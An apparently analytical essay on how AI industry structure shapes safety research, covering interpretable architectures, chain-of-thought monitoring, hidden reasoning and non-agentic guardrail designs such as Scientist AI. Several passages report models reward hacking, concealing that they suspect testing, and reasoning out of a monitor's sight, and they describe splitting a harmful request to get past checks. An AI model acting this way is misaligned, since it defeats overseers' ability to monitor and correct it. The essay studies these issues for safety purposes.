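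Each possible token's score is the sum of contributions from named concepts, unnamed concepts and a remainder. If "aspirin" scores 8, then 5 might come from a concept for painkillers, 2 from an unnamed concept and 1 from the remainder. An operator could lower the score to 3 by switching off the painkiller concept, without retraining the model. On new text, named and unnamed concepts together supplied over 84 percent of the contribution to the scores, so concepts with human labels must have supplied less than that.

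Training Steerling on 1.35 trillion tokens would have taken about 6.5 × 10^22 operations, or roughly $120,000 of computing at the earlier rental price. Staff, failed runs and tagging would add to that, but a small company can afford such an experiment. Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* reports that Steerling's average test score is within about 10 percent of those of open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power. It also finds that adding the concept layer carries a small penalty, which doesn't grow over a thousandfold range of computing power.

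That finding is encouraging, but small models are an imperfect guide to larger ones. The company's smaller models predicted Steerling's loss to within 0.11, a margin larger than the 0.03 difference between the hybrid that Merrill and colleagues trained and its transformer counterpart.

A more serious limit is that everything before the concept layer is still an opaque network. An inspector can see which concepts contributed to a word but not how the network produced them. If a model were misleading a patient, for example, the inspector might see only harmless-looking concepts such as "medicine" and "reassurance".

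A forum post, also called *Steerling-8B*, objects that training a model to match the labels that inspectors rely on could make it look interpretable even if the labelled concepts have no effect on its decisions. Guide Labs can partly answer this objection. Deleting the remainder, which the concepts don't cover, had only a small effect on several tests, so the concepts do drive the output. But a concept labelled "medicine" could also carry information its label doesn't mention, and the contributions would still add up correctly.

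In *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026), Guide Labs suppressed concepts in its model to steer it away from giving instructions for an explosive device. Tests by outsiders trying to get the instructions anyway would give better evidence of whether this works. Outsiders can run the model because Guide Labs released its weights, but the release did not include the training code, which makes it harder for them to train a matching model of ordinary design for comparison.

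### When a model reasons in writing

Current models also reveal some of their reasoning more simply, by writing it down. Before answering a hard question, a reasoning model produces a chain of thought, a series of intermediate steps in ordinary text. A person or another program can check these steps for signs of misbehavior. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) reports that models exploiting a flaw in a task have often written phrases such as "Let's hack".

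The transformer architecture is part of the reason this works. While a transformer computes one token, information moves only from earlier layers to later ones. A result from a late layer can get back to an early layer only if the model writes a token and then reads it. If a network has 60 layers and each can do one step of a calculation, a calculation with 600 sequential steps would have to pass through the written text at least nine times. Training on human writing also gives models a strong tendency to use the text much as people would.

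The text may still leave out important reasoning. A model can do short calculations internally, and it could write harmless steps while working out the harmful part elsewhere. Korbak and colleagues expect many of the worst actions, such as sabotage that avoids detection, to need so much planning that some of it must appear in writing. They admit this is an open question and that some dangerous actions need little reasoning.

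### When the reasoning is hidden

Some newer designs let a model reason without writing out its steps. In 2024 Shibo Hao and co-authors, mostly at Meta, trained a model that takes the list of numbers from its last layer as its next input, instead of first choosing a word. A list of hundreds or thousands of numbers can carry far more information than a word chosen from a vocabulary of 100,000, which carries at most about 17 bits. The list can also represent several possible next steps at once.

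Hao and co-authors used GPT-2, a small model from 2019. On a logic test that requires planning, the model solved 97 percent of the problems with hidden reasoning, compared with 77.5 percent with written reasoning, and took fewer steps. On school mathematics, it did worse with hidden reasoning, solving 34 percent of the problems compared with 43 percent with written reasoning.

Jonas Geiping and co-authors (2025), mostly at universities and public research institutes, used a US government supercomputer to train a model with 3.5 billion parameters. The model runs the same block of layers repeatedly before writing each word, and its scores on reasoning tests improved with more repetitions. Public computing supported the kind of unconventional research that critics of market concentration want, but the resulting design could make models harder to oversee.

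Korbak and colleagues warn that models like these might not need to put any of their thoughts into words. They ask developers to consider this before adopting a new architecture, and to explain the decision publicly if they release the model. According to *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025), the most advanced systems "have to keep looking like LLMs with monitorable chains-of-thought" for such safety cases to work, although a second model might be able to translate hidden reasoning into text.

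Hidden reasoning is the clearest case in which a wider search could make AI less safe. If one of fifty labs found that it halved costs, the other 49 would have a strong reason to copy it. Three or four firms could more easily agree not to use it. Researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic co-wrote the warning, so the leading firms at least know what they might lose. But any one of them, acting alone, could also remove readable reasoning from much of the market.

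Leading firms' models are already showing less of their reasoning in readable text. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has found that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. According to Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules*, in about 29 percent of test transcripts the earlier Mythos Preview suspected that it was being tested but did not write this down.

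Training methods can also make a model harder to inspect, even without a change in architecture. If developers reward a model for reasoning that looks good, it may learn to write acceptable reasoning and do the rest of its reasoning without writing it down. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes errors that exposed the written reasoning of several Claude models to oversight signals during training.

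Outsiders can't tell whether architecture also contributed to the decline. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) treats looped transformers, which repeat layers as Geiping's model does, as the current norm, but the leading American labs keep their designs secret. The labs could publish measurements without revealing those designs. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes two that require few resources, legibility (whether a reader can follow the text) and coverage (whether the text contains the reasoning needed to reach the answer). A model that did most of its reasoning in hidden states could write clear text and still score badly on coverage.

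### Whether inspection tools work on other architectures

A new architecture could also make existing inspection tools useless, though early tests were fairly reassuring. In 2024 Gonçalo Paulo, Thomas Marshall and Nora Belrose tried several tools designed for transformers on two networks without attention, the state-space model Mamba and the modern recurrent network RWKV. Most worked, including one that reads a partial prediction from the middle layers and one that changes a model's behaviour by adjusting the numbers it computes internally.

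The same year, Arnab Sen Sharma, David Atkinson and David Bau located and edited facts in a Mamba model with 2.8 billion parameters, much as others had done in transformers. Methods that rely on attention were harder to adapt, because Mamba has no attention scores to examine. A hybrid that combines Mamba and attention layers for efficiency would need tools for both. These studies used models that are small by current standards, and finding a stored fact is much easier than detecting a model's plan.

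The best evidence on diffusion models comes from Guide Labs, which put its concept layer into both diffusion models and conventional ones. In both, all the company's own measures of interpretability improved with computing power. Because the concept layer was part of each model from the start of training, the result is weak evidence about tools that researchers apply to finished models.

Ordinary improvements to an architecture can also happen to make it easier to inspect. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay by Cammarata from the start-up Goodfire, gives the example of InceptionV1, an older image-recognition network. Researchers had found almost no neurons in its last layer that they could easily interpret. Cammarata retrained the network with later architectural improvements meant to help deep networks learn, keeping its size and training data the same, and could then easily interpret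 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in that layer, with no apparent loss of capability.

Cammarata believes ordinary language models are already far more readable than most researchers think. A preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, suggested that about 90 percent of its neuron responses have one main function and only 2 to 4 percent remain unexplained. Mixture-of-experts models looked similar. Arora, Wu and colleagues offer some support in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, which found that circuits are as compact when described in ordinary neurons as they are with sparse autoencoders, extra networks that researchers train to separate a model's concepts.

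This optimism is hard to reconcile with the 0.4 percent of weights that passed in Pythia-70m, but the two studies address different questions. Cammarata describes what makes a neuron respond, while Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim test whether a description predicts what happens when they remove one weight. Someone might know that a neuron responds to the Titanic without knowing what the next layer does with that signal. The models also differ greatly in size, and Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis. If the hypothesis is correct, developers will have less reason to replace the transformer with something easier to inspect.

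### What Anthropic and Google chose to keep

For years, Anthropic's interpretability team mainly wanted to explain neural networks fully, by breaking them into understandable parts and describing how the parts interact. In December 2026, Lindsey wrote that the team had moved much of its effort to work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and to studies of how models think at other levels of detail. Models now do more reasoning that they don't write down, and Anthropic has had incidents to investigate, including cyber exploits against real people and systems. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith et al., 2025) had already announced a similar change at Google DeepMind.

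A method from May 2026 fits the new priorities. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) used two extra copies of the model under study. One copy turns a list of the model's internal numbers into a written description, and the other rebuilds the numbers from that description. Training rewards the pair for an accurate reconstruction. When Anthropic checked Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, these descriptions revealed cases in which the model's internal numbers represented the situation as a test but its output didn't mention this.

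A description could help rebuild the numbers and still mislead a reader, so the researchers confirmed their findings with other methods. But the tool works on a model Anthropic already sells, and it needs no new architecture. It may also be a first step towards the translator that hidden-state reasoning would require. A model trained to reason entirely in hidden states would be a much harder test, however.

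Anthropic still does some of the older work. In August, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) were still trying to separate the useful connections in a one-layer transformer from irrelevant or harmful ones (*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*). A company that has to explain a recent incident has an obvious reason to move people to faster methods.

Anthropic's choice suggests that a large firm will keep safety research when it applies to current models and produces results soon. This resembles Lensman's account, in which experienced firms value research more when it builds on what they already have. A sparse architecture that needs years of work and 100 times the computing power would not fit an 18-month plan. The change is only weak evidence against concentration, because a small company with the same incidents and deadlines might well have made it too. But two of the three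 leading labs are shifting this way, so the long-term work now depends more on outsiders.

### Designs from large firms and from outside

| Work | Origin | Model size | Effect on inspection | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight-sparse transformers | OpenAI | Up to tens of millions of non-zero weights | Circuits about 16 times smaller | 100 to 1,000 times the computing power |
| Steerling | Guide Labs | 8 billion parameters | Traces words to concepts, but not how the network chose the concepts | Scores within about 10 percent of models trained with 2 to 16 times the computing power |
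| Hidden states fed back as input | Mostly Meta | GPT-2 | Removes written steps | Lower scores in school mathematics |
| Repeated layers | Mostly universities and public institutes | 3.5 billion parameters | Allows more reasoning between written words | More computing for each word |
| Written descriptions of internal states | Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.6 | Reveals some unwritten beliefs | Training two extra copies of the model |

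Large firms and outsiders have both produced work that makes models easier to inspect, as well as designs that could make them harder to inspect. Ownership seems to matter more for how the work is followed up. OpenAI paid for sparse models that it had little prospect of selling, then released them, and outsiders used them for further tests. Dan Mossing, the last author of OpenAI's paper, has since co-written Anthropic's paper on turning internal states into text, so a large firm can lose an experienced researcher from an unusual project without any merger. Guide Labs, whose business is interpretable models, has more reason to persist with its design but far less money to test it at the size of a leading model.

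Goodfire may soon provide a more direct test. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI has discussed acquiring or partnering with the start-up, and that Altman was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. A deal could let Goodfire's researchers check their hypothesis on OpenAI's private models, but it could also leave OpenAI's competitors and the public with less access to the results.

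## Experiments on systems built to be non-agentic or provably bounded

A model that people can inspect may still be an agent, a system that chooses actions to reach a goal. Some researchers want to change the whole system so that it only makes predictions, or acts only within limits that someone has checked. People who say large companies are crowding out safer AI often have these designs in mind. Nearly all of them could contain a transformer, so it is useful to compare each one with an ordinary transformer-based system of similar ability doing the same job.

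### A predictor without goals

Bengio and co-authors proposed a non-agentic system, Scientist AI, in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). LawZero, Bengio's non-profit, is now building it. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), Bengio, Richardson and colleagues explain the design and make a formal case for its safety. They argue that current training can produce goals nobody intended, because a model first learns to imitate human writing, including writing by people who deceive others or protect themselves, and developers then reward it for answers that people like.

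Scientist AI starts by rewriting the training text. Software records measurements, program outputs and proved theorems as facts, and nearly everything else as something that somebody said. LawZero's *The Scientist AI* contrasts "Newton has an apple" with a record that Newton said so in 1666. Whether Newton had the apple becomes a hidden variable, whose probability the system has to estimate.

The central network, the Predictor, learns to give the probability that a statement is true. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of whether it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030, for which the Predictor might output 0.05. An ordinary language model trained on a flat-earth forum learns to write the next post, while the Predictor should learn to explain why somebody wrote it. The best explanation rarely depends on the earth being flat.

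For harder questions, a second component, the Explainer, suggests hidden causes, and the Predictor averages over them. Suppose the Predictor estimates a 30 percent chance that a train will be late. It also estimates a 20 percent chance of snow, with a 90 percent chance of a delay if it snows and 25 percent if it doesn't. The snow estimates imply a 38 percent chance of a delay (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.25), not 30 percent, and training penalises such inconsistencies.

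The main safety rule is that training never rewards the Predictor for what happens after it gives an answer. LawZero illustrates the danger with a footballer who forecasts a defeat and then plays badly to make the forecast come true. Under the rule, developers can't choose between two versions of the Predictor based on how accurate each version's forecasts proved after release. They can only add the outcomes of those forecasts to the data for a later training run.

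Software separate from the Predictor decides whether to release an answer. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether a recipe would produce a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55 percent chance that it would, and a 30 percent chance that giving the user this figure would lead to harm. The software withholds the answer, based on how much releasing it would raise the odds of harm. If the chance of harm without the answer were 1 percent, releasing it would multiply those odds by about 42.

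### LawZero's safety theorem

The worry is that training could produce a Predictor that underestimates harm just often enough for a disaster to get past the guardrail. The main theorem limits the chance of this at any point in training:

chance of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R.

Bengio and colleagues define R by grouping possible Predictors by their training loss, before any training. R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group, and C is the most that training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance of training producing a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million. The proof takes only a few lines, because an average over the groups can't exceed the largest value in any group. Showing that C and R are small is the hard part.

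Bengio and colleagues argue that R is small because serious harm takes many coordinated errors. They imagine a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot that would have to misjudge 100 conversation turns with each of 100 users. If 1 percent of Predictors made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be 10^−20,000.

This tiny number depends on the errors being independent, which the theorem doesn't assume. If a single blind spot, such as a failure to notice harm that builds up slowly, caused all 10,000 errors, the share would be 1 percent. A related weakness, acknowledged in the paper's appendix, is that dangerous Predictors may be much more common if the harmful errors barely affect the loss.

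The argument for a small C is that no training signal points towards harm. This is plausible, but nobody can calculate C or R in practice. Bengio and colleagues suggest searching for dangerous Predictors with similar loss. Finding many would show that R is too large, but a search that found none would not prove R is small.

A more basic objection is that a network may contain knowledge or plans that don't appear in its answers. Bengio and colleagues reply that the Explainer's hidden causes have to be written in ordinary language, and that a false explanation would tend to make the probabilities inconsistent. They accept that this solves only part of the problem, since some of what a network represents may be impossible to put into words. But they argue that a hidden plan would still need a long series of wrong harm estimates, so the argument again depends on C and R.

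Small risks can also compound. If each answer can raise the odds of harm by 1 percent, a thousand answers whose effects accumulate could multiply the odds by about 21,000. The safety case therefore needs a separate check on the whole deployment, for which LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) suggests a running risk budget. The paper says the safety case rests on assumptions and excludes deliberate misuse, isolated honest mistakes and more capable agents built on top of the Predictor.

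### What LawZero has yet to measure

LawZero's main published result is a theorem with untested assumptions. Bengio and colleagues leave the experiments to future work. They list requirements for the software that rewrites the training text but do not supply a finished algorithm. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* reported in November 2026 that LawZero planned to demonstrate its first working products in 2027.

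LawZero says there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety. Even if that is right, an accurate system can need more computation or do less. Averaging over 20 hidden causes takes about 40 probability estimates instead of one. The training rule also excludes reinforcement learning that rewards a model for results in the world, and companies use reinforcement learning to make their agents more capable. No published figures show how large these effects would be.

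*Latent Coherence* (2026) provides part of a baseline by testing whether leading language models, which have had no Scientist AI training, give consistent probabilities when they must infer a hidden cause from evidence in the prompt. An inconsistent guardrail might block or allow the same action depending on how it is asked. But even perfect consistency doesn't guarantee that a model estimates the risk correctly.

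A fuller test, which no one has yet run, would give a trained Predictor and a conventional model of similar ability the same records of AI agents at work. Researchers would count the harmful actions each one missed and the harmless ones it blocked. Developers already use conventional models to monitor other models, so Scientist AI has to do better than those models to show a safety advantage.

### A temperature controller with a proof

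Where LawZero relies on honest estimates of harm, "guaranteed safe AI" relies on proof. David Dalrymple and co-authors, including Bengio, set out the approach in 2024. It has three parts:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings
- a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable
- a verifier, which checks a proof that the system meets the specification, provided the world model is right.

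Consider a storeroom that must stay between 18 and 22°C. In the world model, the temperature rises by 0.5 to 1 degree a minute with the heater on and falls by 0.5 to 1 degree a minute with it off. A neural network decides each minute whether to heat, and nobody understands how it decides. A simple program overrides the network to keep the heater on below 19 degrees and off above 21. The proof then covers every possible temperature:

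- From 18 to just below 19 degrees, the heater is on, so a minute later the room is between 18.5 and 20.
- From 19 to 21 degrees, the network can choose freely. The temperature changes by at most 1 degree, so it stays between 18 and 22.
- From just above 21 to 22 degrees, the heater is off, so a minute later the room is between 20 and 21.5.

A room that starts within the limits therefore stays within them, whatever the network does. The main attraction of the approach is that the proof does not depend on the network's inner workings. An engineer could use a transformer to make the decisions, then replace it with a better one without writing a new proof.

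The drawback is that the network can choose freely only when the room is between 19 and 21 degrees. If the temperature could change by up to 1.5 degrees a minute, that range would shrink to 19.5 to 20.5. Above 2 degrees a minute, there are temperatures at which neither choice is safe. A more cautious world model therefore leaves less room for useful action. If someone leaves the door open in January and the room cools by 3 degrees a minute, the proof no longer applies.

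Engineers have verified larger systems than this, but none close to a general-purpose assistant. In 2017 Guy Katz and co-authors proved limits on the behaviour of experimental neural networks for avoiding aircraft collisions, each with 300 neurons. For such narrow tasks, engineers can prove that a system has a safety property, which is a guarantee that an unverified transformer lacks. Nobody has such a proof for an assistant that writes emails and runs code, so the same comparison can't be made there.

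### What AI-written proofs change

Proofs about software used to take much skilled work. In 2009 an Australian team proved that seL4, the core of a small operating system, met its specification. The proof took about 20 person-years for about 8,700 lines of code.

AI should greatly reduce the labor that work requires. In 2024 Google DeepMind's AlphaProof solved three of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. It wrote its proofs in Lean, a language in which a separate program checks every step, so nobody has to trust the AI. By 2026 AI was writing checked proofs of research-level results. Engineers can also state claims about software in such languages, so a proof about a factory controller or an operating system may take specialists far less time than it once did.

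People still have to choose what to prove. An olympiad problem fits in a few lines that mathematicians interpret the same way, but there is no such agreement about what "cause no serious harm" means. Suppose a system assigns nurses to hospital wards. Moving one nurse from surgery to intensive care slightly raises the chance of a death in surgery and lowers it in intensive care. A rule against ever raising anyone's risk of death would forbid every change to the rota. A workable rule needs numbers for acceptable risk, a definition of what the system caused, and a world model that predicts how patients will do on each ward.

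Supporters of guaranteed safe AI reply that a world model can include probabilities and wide margins of error, and that a specification can start with a few narrow, serious harms. The approach works best where engineers already have good models, as in power grids or industrial machinery. Scientist AI does not need a mathematical definition of harm, because people can describe harm in ordinary language and the Predictor weighs several interpretations. Bengio and colleagues concede that a definition that held up against a system searching for loopholes would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself, but they argue that a guardrail can work with an imperfect definition.

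### Planning within built-in limits

LeCun's "objective-driven" AI, which he set out in 2022, also combines a world model with limits but doesn't require a proof. The system turns what it observes into a list of numbers, then uses a learned world model to predict the results of many possible sequences of actions. It scores each result by how close it is to the goal, with a heavy penalty for breaking a built-in limit. It carries out the first step of the best plan, observes what happened and plans again.

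The safety argument is that users can change the goal but not the limits. A cleverly worded request may get around a chatbot's safety training, but it can't delete a penalty from the calculation that selects the action. In the storeroom, such a system would reject any heater setting it predicts would raise the temperature above 22 degrees.

The weak point is the world model's predictions, and searching for the best plan makes prediction errors more dangerous. Suppose a planner evaluates 10,000 plans, of which 100 would break a limit, and the world model fails to predict 1 percent of those violations. One harmful plan then looks acceptable. A planner that picked at random from the acceptable-looking plans would select it about once in 10,000 tries. But if breaking the limit is a shortcut to the goal, the harmful plan may well get the best score, in which case the planner will select it every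 time.

Replanning after each step helps with errors that appear gradually, but not with a first step that is already harmful. A planner can also reject plans on which several separately trained world models disagree, though this takes more computing and rules out some good plans. Long plans remain difficult. If each step of a prediction is right 99 percent of the time and errors are independent, all 100 steps of a 100-step prediction will be right only 37 percent of the time. The roboticist Martin Hebert told O'Brien that even lifting a mug involves the mug's shape, the hand's movement and the contact between them.

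One of the largest demonstrations is Meta's V-JEPA 2, from June 2025, when LeCun still worked there. Its network is itself a transformer, with 1.2 billion parameters, and learned from more than a million hours of video. After further training on 62 hours of robot data, it planned movements for robot arms in unfamiliar laboratories and successfully picked up and placed objects 65 to 80 percent of the time. Meta compared its task completion with that of a robot model that imitates demonstrations. A safety test would instead give both models the same limit, such as never touching a person's hand, and count the violations.

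### Dividing work among specialists

The "Expert Orchestration" proposal by Quirke and colleagues (2025) would change how people use existing models without changing the models themselves. A set of judges scores many models on qualities such as factual accuracy, legality and bias. A router uses these scores to send each request, or each part of it, to the most suitable model. It might send a contract question to a legal model and simple arithmetic to a very cheap one. Judges can also compare several finished answers and pick the best.

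They argue that specialized models are safer partly because they are easier to test. A model that only answers tax questions gets a narrower range of requests than a general assistant, so testers can cover more of them. Fixing it also doesn't affect the system's other models, such as a medical one. Users can see which model answered and choose the qualities they care about. Six of the ten authors work at Martian, a company that sells routing software, so the proposal also supports its business.

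The proposal cites Condorcet's jury theorem, under which a majority of independent judges is more reliable than one judge if each is right more often than not. If three independent judges are each right 80 percent of the time, their majority is right about 90 percent of the time. If all three are adapted versions of one model and make the same mistakes, the majority is right only 80 percent of the time. Judges that all come from one or two developers are less likely to have different weaknesses, so consolidation could directly reduce safety even if no one abandons an architecture.

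Splitting a task can also create risks. A router might break a dangerous request into a chemistry question, a purchasing question and a shipping question, each harmless enough for a specialist to answer. A judge that reads the combined answer could catch this, but it would need broad knowledge, much like the general models the proposal is meant to replace.

Routing is already used at large scale. OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025 with a router that chose between a fast model and a slower reasoning model. Researchers mainly evaluate routers, including the HybridLLM and CARROT systems that Quirke and colleagues cite, on quality and cost. Routing can lower the average cost of an answer, although running several models and judges on each request raises it. The research lacks a comparison between an orchestrated system and a single model of equal ability on the same harmful requests, including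 requests that become harmful only when somebody combines the answers.

### Lack of money or technical difficulty

None of these four designs has yet shown a measured safety advantage over a transformer-based system of similar general ability, and funding only partly explains this.

AMI Labs raised about a billion dollars in its first year, so LeCun's approach does not seem short of money. Its main obstacle is technical, since nobody knows how to build a world model accurate enough to trust over long plans in unfamiliar places. Expert Orchestration needs less money and faces a smaller technical obstacle, because the models and routers already exist and a university could afford to run the missing safety comparison. Quirke and colleagues blame its slow adoption partly on users' preference for one assistant that does everything.

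A modest grant could now fund substantial progress on guaranteed safe AI for narrow tasks, such as controlling a chemical plant. The main expense there was expert labour, which AI-written proofs should reduce. For systems that act in the open world, even a much larger grant would not settle how to define harm.

Scientist AI has both problems, at different scales. LawZero can afford a small experiment, since the $113,000 scaling comparison described earlier would use only a tiny part of its starting funds. The obstacle is unfinished work, such as the software for rewriting the training text. LawZero has had only 18 months and about 40 staff, a number Patriquin (2026) reports in *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*.

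Money matters more for a full-size system. TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans* reports Bengio's view that a guardrail must be at least as smart as the AI it monitors. LawZero hopes a demonstration will persuade donors, governments or AI companies to pay for training at the scale of the leading models. A single training run on the scale of GPT-4 would cost more than LawZero's starting budget, and the guardrail would have to improve each time the leading companies released a better model. LawZero is seeking money from the Canadian government, partly for computing power. In July Nvidia donated computing resources that LawZero (2026) called essential for training and evaluating parts of the system at scale.

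LawZero could save money by starting from an existing open-weight model, and Bengio has said that open-source models will help to train the system. Such models might weaken the safety case, depending on how LawZero uses them. The argument that R (the share of dangerous Predictors before training begins) is small assumes an unstructured starting point, which a network that has already learned to imitate people would not be.

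Even a finished guardrail would need cooperation from the companies whose models it checks. Patriquin reports that LawZero's immediate goal is a tool that attaches to other companies' models. To block an AI agent's harmful action in time, the tool would need to see the agent's activity and have the power to stop it, and only the company running the agent can grant both. In a market with three leading developers, an agreement with one could protect a large share of users, but if all three refused, the guardrail could not be used on the most capable models.
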